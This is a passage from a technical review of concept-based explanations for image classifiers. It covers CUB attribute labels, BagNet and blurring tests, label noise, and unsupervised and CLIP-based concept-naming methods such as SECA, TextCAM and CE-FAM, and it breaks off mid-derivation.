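To find out where the rest of the information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They replaced an ordinary network with BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square patch, and took each concept's highest value over all the patches as its score. They trained these models on the class-level attributes alone, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores.

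| Network | Patch width | Attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but attribute accuracy by only about 5. Most of the species information in ResNet50's scores apparently came from beyond a local patch. Some of the loss is legitimate, because a 9-pixel patch cannot show the shape of a wing. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that BagNets may differ from ResNet50 in more than patch size. They point out that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the attributes support. But the same design trained on image-level labels reached only 25.2%, and the range around 37.5% has no stated width, so the agreement is loose.

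Even with small patches, a score can come from the wrong part of the bird. Each score in a BagNet can be traced to one patch, so Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch lay near the part the attribute describes. They counted a hit if the patch was within about 34 pixels of CUB's point for that part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They included only cases where the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted that the attribute was present.

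| Part described | Hits, class-level training | Hits, image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. This works because every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels and the head is a good guide to the species, so the head predicts "yellow belly" as well as it predicts "black crown". Image-level labels weaken this shortcut, because the belly's label can change between photographs of the same species, but they don't remove it. Results for tails and legs remain very poor under both kinds of training.

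This may be the audit's most damaging result for methods that match saliency maps. Suppose a classifier relies on a bird's head, and its saliency map correctly highlights the head. If the attribute predictor learned from class-level labels, its map for "yellow belly" may also peak on the head. SANE's ranking formula would then score the two maps as a close match and could return "yellow belly" for a classifier that didn't use the belly. That explanation would be false even though each map accurately showed what its own network relied on.

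### Blurring the evidence

Maps can be checked against part positions only if the model produces a map for each concept, but blurring works for any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that an attribute describes and recorded how far the attribute's score fell. If the "red wing" score depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score more than blurring a random area.

The CEM's attribute scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034 when the relevant part was blurred, compared with about 0.017 for a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The model evidently used those parts to identify the bird, but their attribute scores barely changed. A saliency map for the species could therefore correctly highlight the wing, and the "red wing" score could be high, even if the wing had little effect on that score.

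The BagNet-33 model was more responsive. Blurring the right part lowered its scores by an average of 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for a random area. These falls are not comparable in size with the CEM's because BagNet-33's scores run from −1 to 1. Most of the fall for the right part came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their attributes by only 0.135.

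Blurring the part that an attribute names, to see whether the attribute's score changes, is quick enough to do before matching any attribute map to a saliency map. If blurring the belly leaves the "yellow belly" score unchanged, the match means little. If the score does change, that shows only that the belly mattered, not which of its properties did.

### Training on wrong labels

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) deliberately added errors to the class-level labels, rather than studying CUB's existing errors as the audit did. They flipped each label at random with a fixed probability and trained a concept bottleneck model on the result.

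| Labels flipped | Attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

Rare attributes help explain the collapse at 40%. Suppose that 10 of 100 photographs show a red crown. After 40% of the labels are flipped, 6 of those 10 are still labelled "yes", but so are 36 of the other 90, so only one "yes" label in seven is correct. The model's 85.4% for attributes also sounds better than it is, since answering "no" every time might score about as well.

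Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the attributes lost more accuracy than average, and these were often the ones that mattered most for identifying a species. Even with every attribute score corrected to its true value, the model trained on 40% noise identified only 53.1% of the birds, because its final classifier had also learned from the noisy labels. On Animals with Attributes 2, species accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 41.9%.

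The 4.0% figure comes from a design that trains the attribute predictor and the final classifier separately. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* also covers a design that trains the two together. On the animal pictures, this design still identified 81.7% of the animals at 40% noise, down from 88.8% with clean labels, but it got only 57.4% of the attributes right, when a coin flip would get 50%. A model can therefore keep much of its accuracy at identifying species even when its attribute scores have lost most of their meaning.

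The loss caused by 18% random noise is a poor guide to the loss caused by CUB's 18% of conflicts, because random and class-level errors affect a model differently. Random flips differ from one photograph to the next, so a model cannot learn them as a rule, and its measured accuracy falls. A class-level error is the same for every photograph of a species, so a model can easily learn it, which can leave measured accuracy high and make the explanations wrong. Park and colleagues also tried more structured errors, such as confusing one wing colour with another, and found broadly similar losses, but they did not test errors that are constant within a species.

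### Things nobody labelled

A dataset can have accurate labels and still omit what a model responds to. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier whose class scores are exact sums of contributions from concepts it learned without labels. They compared some of these concepts with PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects.

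The model responded consistently to grass, helmets, people, a floral dress and the mast of a ship, but the annotations outlined none of them. Some existing outlines were too coarse to separate a minivan's windows or the white stripe on a dog's face. Measuring a concept's overlap with labelled parts, a standard way to judge it, would make a reliable grass detector look inconsistent.

Concepts that the annotations leave out can still affect the classifier's output. When the classifier mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, concepts for jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores of both classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues illustrate these gaps with chosen examples but do not count them, so the evidence shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

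CUB users create a gap of this kind when they make the usual cut from 312 attributes to 112. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* reports that people gave substantial probability to attributes that this cut removes. An analyst who works with the shorter list cannot name those attributes, even though the original workers labelled them.

The effect of a missing label depends on the method. If a saliency map highlights the grass under a dog, a table of average saliency per labelled part has no row for the grass, and the dog's legs may rank highest because they are closest to it. The analyst can at least check how much of the total saliency lies outside the labelled parts. SANE's output doesn't show that a label is missing, because its formula always ranks some attribute first.

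## What can be done when a dataset has no attribute labels?

An analyst can borrow attribute labels from another dataset, search the images for recurring visual patterns, or pay people to describe what the saliency maps highlight. All three take much less work than labelling every image, but the resulting attributes are less certain.

### Borrowing attributes from another dataset

In *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019) wanted to explain predictions of how scenic a landscape is. Their 200,000 outdoor photographs from the UK had scores from the public but no attribute labels, so they picked 33 attributes that seemed relevant, such as "ocean", "rugged" and "wire", from the SUN Attribute Dataset, a separate collection of about 14,000 labelled scenes.

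Their method, SIAM, is a network with two stages. The first stage computes a coarse map for each attribute, much like SANE's attribute activation maps. The second predicts the scenicness from these maps alone. Write $A_i(x,y)$ for the map of attribute $i$ and $T_i(x,y)$ for a learned template that sets how much the attribute counts at each location. The prediction is

$$\hat s = b + \sum_i w_i \sum_{x,y} T_i(x,y)\,A_i(x,y),$$

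where $w_i$ is the attribute's overall weight and $b$ is a constant. A class activation map adds up channels with no names, whereas this sum has a separate term for each named attribute, so a user can read off what each one contributed and where. The templates are informative too. "Farming" raises the score in the bottom half of a picture and lowers it in the top third. The price is that SIAM replaces the original model instead of explaining it, as concept bottleneck models do.

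Training alternates between the two datasets. A SUN photograph updates only the attribute stage, using its attribute labels, while a landscape updates both stages, using its scenicness score. Because the landscapes have no attribute labels to train on, the "rugged" map, for example, could slowly turn into a detector of anything scenic. To prevent this, Marcos and colleagues gave the scenicness loss a tenth of the weight of the attribute loss. They also had four people label 90 landscapes with the 33 attributes as a check.

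| Model | Scenicness error | Attribute precision, SUN | Attribute precision, 90 landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.99 | – | – |
| SIAM, stages trained separately | 1.24 | 0.331 | 0.449 |
| SIAM, stages trained together | 1.01 | 0.418 | 0.501 |

Training the stages together nearly closed the gap in scenicness error and also improved attribute detection on both datasets, so the maps seem to have kept their meaning. But 90 pictures are few for 33 attributes, and one or two maps could have lost their meaning without changing the average much. Marcos and colleagues point out that 0.501 matches the agreement among the four labellers, 0.496, which partly reflects how vague some of the attributes are.

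Attributes borrowed from another dataset can fail when the detector makes mistakes on the new pictures. SIAM mistook a reflection in water for a road, which lowered the score, and a reflection on a lake for ice, which raised it. The detector might have made these mistakes on SUN photographs too, and a user can at least spot them in the maps.

The other failure, in which the list has no word for what matters in a picture, is harder to notice. SIAM underrated a picture of a vintage tram because the closest attributes on the list were "metal" and "transport", which usually count against a landscape. It overrated a landfill because "rugged" and "mountain" outweighed the signs of dirt. The attribute maps contained no obvious mistakes in either case, so a user who saw only the maps would have had no warning.

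### Clustering salient patches

Plummer and colleagues describe a variant of SANE that finds its own attributes, for datasets with no labels or with too few. It assumes that a useful attribute will often appear in the regions that saliency maps highlight. The steps are these:

1. For a query image, find the images most similar to it.
2. Make a saliency map over the query for each of these reference images.
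3. Find the location where the most maps peak, such as one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. Keep only the references whose maps peak there, and of those only the most similar.
4. For each remaining reference, make a saliency map over the reference itself and cut out a patch of 30 by 30 pixels around the peak.
5. Enlarge the patches to the size of a full image and compute their embeddings.
6. Repeat this for many queries and cluster all the patches. Each cluster counts as one attribute, and an image has every attribute whose cluster contains one of its patches.

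The third step assumes that references that match the query in the same place probably match it for the same reason. This is reasonable for a shirt collar but less so for a white lace sleeve, where one reference may match the colour and another the lace. The clustering can still separate colour from lace if other queries supply white patches without lace.

Plummer and colleagues then ran the full SANE method with clusters in place of labels. They also tried clustering whole images, which does not use the saliency maps.

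| Attributes | Fashion, insertion | Fashion, deletion | Animals, insertion | Animals, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | −6.3 | 2.1 | −8.5 |
| Clusters of whole images | 29.4 | −9.7 | 4.8 | −22.6 |
| Clusters of salient patches | 30.2 | −10.3 | 5.4 | −22.9 |
| Human labels | 31.5 | −11.8 | 6.2 | −24.1 |

The patch clusters use no labels, yet they cover between 73% and 92% of the distance from random to human labels. Little of this comes from the saliency maps, which add less than one point in every column over clustering whole images. Plummer and colleagues write that whole-image clustering did better on animals, and suggest that it benefits from seeing more of the background, but their table shows patches ahead by 0.6 and 0.3 points. Either the text or the table must be wrong, though the difference is too small to matter much.

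The text describes the random row as assigning images to clusters at random, but its four scores are identical to those for choosing a human-labelled attribute at random in the main experiment. If Plummer and colleagues reused those scores, the table has no baseline for random clusters.

Another problem with the animal scores is that the test replaces one species with another. Clusters based on the similarity model's embeddings would probably follow species too, so they could score well without corresponding to anything a person would call an attribute. Plummer and colleagues call the results initial and say the approach needs more investigation.

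### Attributes from class labels alone

Attribute discovery can also start from class labels, which most datasets have. In *Weakly Supervised Recovery of Semantic Attributes*, Ali, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2021) hid the attribute labels of four datasets during training, then checked whether the network had learned the attributes.

One method is based on how botanists identify a plant, by asking a short series of simple questions. The network encodes each image as a few hundred features, each of which can take only a few values. A small neural network and a decision tree of limited depth then each predict the class from these features. A penalty for disagreement between the two classifiers pushes the network towards features that work in short rules. A second penalty keeps most features at zero, since most attributes are absent from any one picture.

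Ali and colleagues score the result by finding the learned feature that best matches each true attribute. They measure each match with the F1 score, which is high when a feature has few false alarms and few misses, and average the scores. They then find the best-matching attribute for each feature, average those scores too, and combine the two averages.

| Method | CUB | Animals with Attributes 2 | aYahoo | aPascal |
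|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tree-shaped network | 33.0 | 66.2 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Network with discrete features | 40.2 | 80.3 | 55.8 | 56.3 |
| The same, mostly zeros | 41.8 | 83.3 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Full method | 42.6 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 61.7 |

The full method scored best on every dataset. On CUB, it identified species with 79.8% accuracy, almost the same as without the penalties. But roughly two thirds of the improvement over a plain network with discrete features comes from keeping most features at zero. The tree, which is the new idea, adds 0.8 to 2.3 points.

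A network can also score well while having learned very little. The older tree-shaped network identified only 7.2% of the animals correctly, yet it scored 66.2, most of the way to 84.7. One reason is that the scoring procedure has many candidates to choose from. For CUB, it turns the features into 16,384 yes-or-no features and picks the best match for each of 312 attributes, so some will match by luck. High scores are even easier to get on the animal dataset because its labels are class-level, so a feature that recognises a group of species will match them.

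Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the problem has no unique answer, because many sets of attributes could produce the same classes. If every species with a red crown in a dataset also has a red belly, the class labels cannot show which of the two a feature should detect. Their scoring procedure also needs the hidden attribute labels to match features to attributes, so an analyst without those labels would have no way to tell which feature means "yellow belly".

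### Starting from a list of phrases

ConEx, the method by Elisha and colleagues, avoids nameless features by starting with words. A language model, GPT-4o, proposes phrases for each class, ranging from "floppy ears" to "friendly expression" for golden retrievers. The text-prompted segmenter then searches the pictures of the class for each phrase. ConEx keeps a concept if the segmenter finds it in at least 15% of the pictures and the outlines overlap sufficiently with the object. No person labels anything, but ConEx still depends on a model trained to connect images with text, namely the segmenter.

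The filter left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet's thousand classes and 348 for CUB's 200 species. A stricter filter made both the insertion and deletion scores worse, probably because it removed useful concepts, and a looser one made them worse still by letting in noise. The overlap rule also has a drawback that Elisha and colleagues do not discuss. ConEx would probably discard "snow" as a concept for wolves, even if the classifier relied on it, because snow hardly overlaps with the wolf's outline.

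Each concept $t$ gets a vector with one weight $v_{t,k}$ per channel, which ConEx computes from cut-out segments. The map of where the concept appears has the same form as a class activation map, with the concept's weights in place of the class's:

$$M_t(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k v_{t,k}\, f_k(x,y)\Big).$$

ConEx rescales this map to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the map of what contributed to the class, computed using only the concept's channels. The final heat map is the sum of these products, each weighted by the relative fall in class probability when the concept's region is blacked out. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25.

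Blacking out regions makes unnatural pictures, so Elisha and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail can each be left out. One of its scores measures how well the importance an explanation assigns to each part matches the change in the class score when that part is missing. ConEx scored 0.64 and Grad-CAM 0.56. A score of 0.5 means no relationship, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28. ConEx also received the five parts as a ready-made list, so this test evaluated its maps but not its ability to discover concepts.

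Elisha and colleagues propose two further measures for the concept vectors. The first is the average similarity between a concept's vector and new segments that show the concept. ConEx scored 0.68 with ResNet50, while three older discovery methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56. The second is whether moving in the direction of the vector would raise the class score, and ConEx also did best on this. But the segments in the first test come from the segmenter that ConEx relies on. If the segmenter outlined the wrong thing as "yellow beak", the vector and the test segments would contain the same mistake and still be similar.

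### Asking people what the maps highlight

People can label what the saliency maps highlight after the maps are made. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) introduces SECA, a system that makes saliency maps for a random sample of pictures and shows them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers draw a box around each thing they recognise in the highlighted areas, name it in one word and add its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". Software then merges spelling variants and near-synonyms, and a statistical test identifies the concepts associated with a particular prediction. The strength of each association is measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1.

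Relating words to predictions helps to resolve the ambiguity of a heat map. In one test, Balayn and colleagues added a white date stamp to every picture of a woman and a yellow one to every picture of a man, then trained a network to classify pedestrians as male or female. A saliency map that highlights the stamp looks much the same for both classes. SECA's top concept was "yellow year", with a V of 0.96, and "yellow" alone had 0.94. SECA identified the colour because that was the difference between the two classes of stamp. In ordinary photographs, several properties differ at once. If ambulances are the only vehicles with orange stripes, both "orange" and "stripe" will be associated with the prediction "ambulance", and SECA cannot show which one the model used.

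SECA found all the marks that Balayn and colleagues had planted in four versions of the pedestrian data. But in these tests the researchers, who knew what they had planted, described the saliency maps themselves. The evidence on paid workers comes from a smaller comparison, on a network that distinguishes between lobsters, sharks and tench (a kind of fish). The workers' results below treat the researchers' own descriptions as correct.

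| Level of detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine ("rice", "tomato") | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Medium ("food") | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Coarse ("background") | 0.57 | 1.00 |

At the finest level, about half of the workers' concepts had no counterpart in the researchers' list. Balayn and colleagues blame this mostly on vocabulary, since a worker who wrote "oyster" did not match a researcher who wrote "shellfish". Some workers also distinguished between kinds of shark fin, which the researchers did not. The vocabulary explanation is plausible, and the workers did find the main shortcuts, such as water around sharks and plates under lobsters. But nobody recalculated the scores after correcting for vocabulary, so the true accuracy is unknown.

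Collecting these descriptions is fairly cheap. Workers took 28 minutes on average to describe ten pictures, and three workers described each set. Balayn and colleagues found that 300 pictures were enough to recover nearly all concepts with a V above 0.2, and 100 were enough for those above 0.4. At that pace, 300 pictures take about 42 hours of work, or $420 at $10 an hour. These figures are for tasks with two or three classes, and a task with a thousand classes would need far more. The descriptions also cover only what one model's maps highlighted, so a different model may need a new round.

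### Yes-or-no judgements

Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, ask annotators for only yes-or-no answers. In their method, CRAYON, people see a picture with its Grad-CAM map and answer one question, such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Two people judge each map, and CRAYON discards the map if they disagree. It then retrains the network to keep the highlights people approved of and move the others elsewhere. Lee and colleagues collected answers from 5,893 people for three datasets.

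One of these, Waterbirds, consists mostly of waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so networks learn to rely on the background. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background. CRAYON raised accuracy on the worst combination from 28.4% to 72.3%. The best method that used full outlines of the birds reached 64.6%, and one that used boxes reached 66.4%. With answers for about 500 of the 4,795 training pictures, CRAYON reached 69.7%. At five seconds per answer, collecting them would take less than an hour and a half.

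Lee and colleagues also showed people the picture regions that activated each channel most and asked whether the highlight was on the bird. Switching off the 1,034 channels that people judged irrelevant, about half of the total, raised the worst accuracy to 69.0%. Combining this with the judgements of whole maps raised it to 76.0%.

CRAYON requires little work from people because they don't have to describe what the highlighted thing looks like. This is enough for Waterbirds, where the bird and the misleading background are in different parts of the image. It wouldn't distinguish the two classifiers of cubes and balls, one of which used colour and the other shape, because people would have answered "yes" for both. Yes-or-no judgements can therefore correct which part of an image a model uses, but they don't provide an attribute to label the saliency map with.

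### Naming a cluster

The clusters in SANE's label-free variant have no names, so someone has to look at the patches and decide what they have in common. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists ambiguous interpretation as one of the four main limitations of learning concepts without labels. Balayn and colleagues give an example from ACE, an older method that clusters image segments. One cluster contained grey water, grey shark fins and grey shark stomachs, so it might stand for either the colour grey or the body of a shark.

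Different analysts may also give the same cluster different names. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 people organised a collection of images by concepts they chose themselves. About 60% of the concepts came from only one person, and no concept came from all 20. This is only indirect evidence, because the participants were sorting images rather than interpreting a model.

People can find a cluster easy to name and still misunderstand what it represents. In the user study by Elisha and colleagues, people said they recognised 62% of the concepts found by the discovery method MCD, but they matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples only 34% of the time. With ACE, they said they recognised 50% of the concepts but made the right match more often.

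Software can name the clusters instead of the analyst. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) compares each cluster with a bank of labelled concepts and names it after the best match. Every cluster gets a name, even if nothing in the bank fits well, and several clusters can get the same name. The bank also needs labels, which the analyst lacks. An image-text model such as CLIP can suggest names without a labelled bank, but its suggestions can be wrong too.

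The analyst can test any proposed name for a cluster on new pictures that separate its possible meanings. For the grey cluster, these would be pictures of grey water without a shark and of sharks that are not grey. If the model's features place the water pictures in the cluster but not the shark pictures, "grey" is a better name than "shark". The test needs a few labelled pictures per cluster, and it works only if the analyst has thought of the right alternatives.

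## Can image-text models name what a saliency map highlights?

An analyst without attribute labels can use an image-text model instead. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on images and captions written by people, so that they map an image and its caption to nearby points in a shared space. The cosine similarity between a photograph and the phrase "a photo of a curved beak" then gives a rough score for how well the phrase fits, and the analyst doesn't have to label any images to get it.

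However, CLIP only describes the image, and an explanation has to describe what a different network, the classifier, responded to. The methods below differ mainly in how they connect CLIP to the classifier.

### Word vectors before CLIP

Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, named a classifier's channels without CLIP. Their method, LaViSE, uses GloVe, a table of vectors for 400,000 words. These vectors were computed from Wikipedia so that related words have similar vectors. LaViSE learns to map channels into this vector space by training on a generic dataset such as Visual Genome, where people have drawn boxes around objects and named them.

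For each named object, LaViSE keeps only the part of the channels inside the object's box, and a small network turns it into a vector $\hat v$. Training brings $\hat v$ closer to the vector $v_t$ of the object's name than to the vector $v_c$ of any other name, by penalising

$$\sum_{c \neq t} \max(0,\ 1 - v_t\cdot\hat v + v_c\cdot\hat v).$$

LaViSE outputs a point in a space of words, so it can return a word that is missing from the labels, such as "stadium" when a dataset might label only footballs. To name a channel, LaViSE scales every other channel by how closely its map resembles that channel's map, then translates the result into words. It repeats this for the pictures that activate the channel most, and the most frequent words become the channel's name.

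Paid raters looked at the highlighted parts of 15 pictures per channel and judged whether LaViSE's words fitted them. For the last block of layers in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the top word had a precision of 46%, compared with 24% for Network Dissection, the method by Bau and colleagues that matches channels to labelled regions. One block earlier, the figures were 26% and 20%. These figures don't measure whether a word explains a prediction. LaViSE also still needs labels from another dataset. The ones it used from Visual Genome name objects, so it gives little information about colour or texture.

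### From channels to phrases

TextCAM, the method by Zhao and colleagues, replaces the labelled dataset with CLIP and works on a whole saliency map instead of one channel. It starts from the same sum as a class activation map:

1. For each channel $k$, TextCAM averages the channel's values over each picture in a reference set. It keeps the 100 pictures with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest.
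2. CLIP turns these 200 pictures into points. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the direction $p_k$ that best separates the two groups, meaning that it puts them far apart relative to the spread within each group.
3. For picture $x$ and class $c$, TextCAM adds up the directions. It weights each one by the channel's class weight $w_k^c$ and its average value $a_k(x)$:

$$T_c(x) = \sum_k w_k^c\, a_k(x)\, p_k .$$

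4. A regression finds a few phrases whose CLIP vectors add up to roughly $T_c(x)$.

The third step keeps the information that a saliency map loses. In the beak example, the map has the value 12 whether the two channels contribute equally or the yellow channel contributes everything. The text vector is $6p_{\text{yellow}} + 6p_{\text{curve}}$ in the first case and $12p_{\text{yellow}}$ in the second, and these vectors point in different directions.

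For the last step, let the columns of $E$ be the CLIP vectors of all the candidate phrases, and let $\omega$ hold one weight per phrase. TextCAM solves

$$\min_{\omega \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|T_c - E\omega\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i \omega_i + \beta\,\omega^\top G\,\omega,$$

where $G$ contains the similarity of every pair of different phrases. The $\alpha$ term pushes most weights to zero. The $\beta$ term discourages near-synonyms, so that "golden" and "yellow" don't both take up a place. The explanation consists of the phrases with the largest weights, usually five.

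TextCAM can also draw a separate map for each phrase. It divides the channels into five groups so as to minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{5} n_m\,\|\mu_m - e_m\|^2,$$

where $e_m$ is the vector of phrase $m$, $n_m$ the number of channels in its group, and $\mu_m$ the average of their terms in the sum for $T_c$. Each channel starts in the group of the nearest phrase, and the algorithm moves channels one at a time as long as the total falls. The map for a phrase is the class activation map computed from its group alone:

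$$M_c^m(x,y) = \sum_{k \in G_m} w_k^c\, f_k(x,y).$$

Before any rescaling, the five maps add up to the original one. For a photograph of an American egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different parts of the bird. But every channel must belong to exactly one group, so a channel that responds to both blue heads and black heads counts towards only one of them, and a channel unrelated to all five phrases still contributes to one of the maps.

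### What the tests of TextCAM measured

TextCAM got the best result on the two classifiers of red and blue cubes and balls, whose heat maps were almost the same. It gave the right word for all 100 test pictures of each classifier, a shape for one and a colour for the other. It chose from six words, "red", "blue", "yellow", "cube", "ball" and "cylinder", so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

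This shows that TextCAM can distinguish two classifiers that a heat map cannot, at least in simple rendered scenes. But the right word was also the name of the class, so a program that printed the classifier's output would also have scored 100%, as long as the classifier was right. The harder and more useful case is a classifier that relies on something other than what its class names suggest.

Zhao and colleagues repaired a shape classifier trained on pictures in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. They switched off 175 of its 2,048 channels, and its accuracy on pictures with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. They describe the repair as guided by TextCAM, but a separate linear classifier, which they had trained on colour labels, selected the channels, so the repair still needed labels.

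The repair may also have done little to reduce the classifier's reliance on colour. Accuracy on pictures with the usual colours rose as well, from 87.7% to 95.3%, so the accuracy gap between these pictures and the balanced ones only shrank from 12 points to 11. With 300 pictures in each set, that change is well within the margin of error. TextCAM's words reportedly shifted from colours to shapes after the repair, which would be a good sign for the classifier but is hard to reconcile with such a small change in the gap.

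Another test used four collections from DomainNet, a dataset of the same kinds of objects in different styles. For networks trained on sketches and quick drawings, TextCAM returned mostly shape words, while colour words were more common for clip art. One would expect this difference if the words reflect what the networks use, but line drawings also have little colour for CLIP to detect, so the words may merely describe the pictures.

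On ImageNet and CUB, the evidence for TextCAM consists of example pictures with plausible phrases. The CUB phrases paraphrased the dataset's own attribute list, so TextCAM still relied on such a list there. The paper also states that TextCAM improves human understanding, but it contains no user study.

### Names that come from the context

TextCAM computes a channel's direction from whole pictures, although the channel may respond to only a small part of each. Suppose a channel responds to yellow beaks, and most of the 100 pictures that activate it show gulls by the sea. The direction that separates these pictures from the others will reflect gulls, water and sky as well as beaks. "Seabird" may then fit the direction better than "yellow beak", even if the saliency map covers only the beak.

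*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) describes the same problem in CLIP-Dissect, an older method that names channels by comparing their activations with CLIP's scores for whole images. A feature that responds to licence plates may be named "car". To fix this, the paper uses a version of CLIP that gives a vector for each patch of the image, and chooses the phrase whose scores rise and fall with the feature from patch to patch. A licence-plate feature is inactive on a car's doors, so "car" should fit it less well. TextCAM could in principle use patches in the same way.

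Another weakness is the small number of pictures. TextCAM uses a version of CLIP with 512 dimensions, where a direction can almost always separate 200 points perfectly into two groups, even if the groups are random. Every channel therefore gets a direction, whether or not its top pictures have anything in common. TextCAM has no equivalent of TCAV's comparison with random pictures, which filters out such directions.

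CLIP also has trouble matching properties to objects. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) shows that for a picture of a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP scores "purple lemon" above "yellow lemon". The phrase "purple lemon" covers more of the picture because "purple" describes the eggplant. When the objects had unusual colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant, CLIP chose between the colours almost at random.

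*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether CLIP matches colours to the right objects. It paired each picture with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score 56% of the time on CLEVR scenes and about 50% on two other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Yet simple classifiers could read the colour of each object from CLIP's image vectors alone, so the vectors contain this information, but CLIP doesn't reliably use it when comparing images with text.

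CLIP can match a bird with a yellow beak and a black crown to "yellow" and "black" without establishing which part has which colour. The rendered scenes in the TextCAM test mostly avoided this problem because each had one target object and the candidates were single words.

### One map for each phrase

CE-FAM, by Kuroki and Yamasaki, starts from the phrase and looks for the region where it applies. It adds a small network, the translator, to the classifier. The translator takes the average value of every channel from four layers (3,840 numbers for a ResNet50) and learns to reproduce the vector that CLIP produces for the same image. Training uses ImageNet photographs and needs no labels.

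With $z$ for the channel averages, $h$ for the translator and $E_{\text{text}}(t)$ for CLIP's vector of phrase $t$, the phrase's score is

$$S^t = h(z)\cdot E_{\text{text}}(t).$$

CE-FAM then draws a Grad-CAM map at each of the four layers, using $S^t$ instead of a class score. It replaces the most important channels in each layer with that layer's average value and picks the layer where this lowers $S^t$ most.

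To find out whether the phrase mattered for the classification, CE-FAM replaces the same channels again and this time tracks the probability of the class. The phrase counts in favour of the class if the probability falls and against it if the probability rises.

Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the maps on Broden, a dataset in which people have outlined the concepts. They scored each map so that 0 is as good as a random map and 1 is perfect, and counted scores above 0.5 as hits. The table gives the hit rates for each method's top-ranked map, with a ResNet50. CLIP-Dissect and WWW match phrases to individual channels.

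| Method | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 14.7% | 5.0% | 15.4% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| WWW | 11.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| CE-FAM | 29.9% | 11.0% | 4.4% | 14.5% | 14.9% |

CE-FAM does best on average, but it still misses about 85% of the time. It is weakest on colours, where CLIP-Dissect scores more than three times as high. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour and that adding many together introduces noise. The test excluded textures because Broden has no outlines for them. Picking the best of four candidate maps by checking them against the outlines raised the average to 24.7%, but a user has no outlines to check against.

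The contributions are less well tested, because nobody knows a concept's true contribution. In one example, the classifier mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct class. Covering the yellow regions changed the classifier's answer to indigo bunting. This is better evidence than a plausible phrase because it came from changing the picture. But covering a region doesn't isolate the effect of its colour, and the channels most important for "yellow" may also respond to other things. Kuroki and Yamasaki did not test CE-FAM with users.

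### Fitting the features to named maps

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use CLIP's scores at particular places in the picture. In their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the language model GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 phrases of two or three words for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. The phrases cannot include the class name.

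LAD then makes 49 copies of each picture, each with a small red circle at a different point on a 7 by 7 grid. CLIP scores how well each copy matches each phrase. The circle makes these scores depend more on the marked spot, so the 49 scores for a phrase form a rough map of where it applies.

The next step connects these maps to the classifier. Let $A$ be a table of the classifier's last-layer features, with one row for each grid cell in each picture and one column per channel. Let $S$ be the table of CLIP scores, with the same rows and one column per phrase. LAD keeps $S$ fixed and finds the table $W$ that solves

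$$\min_{W \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A - S W^\top\|^2 .$$

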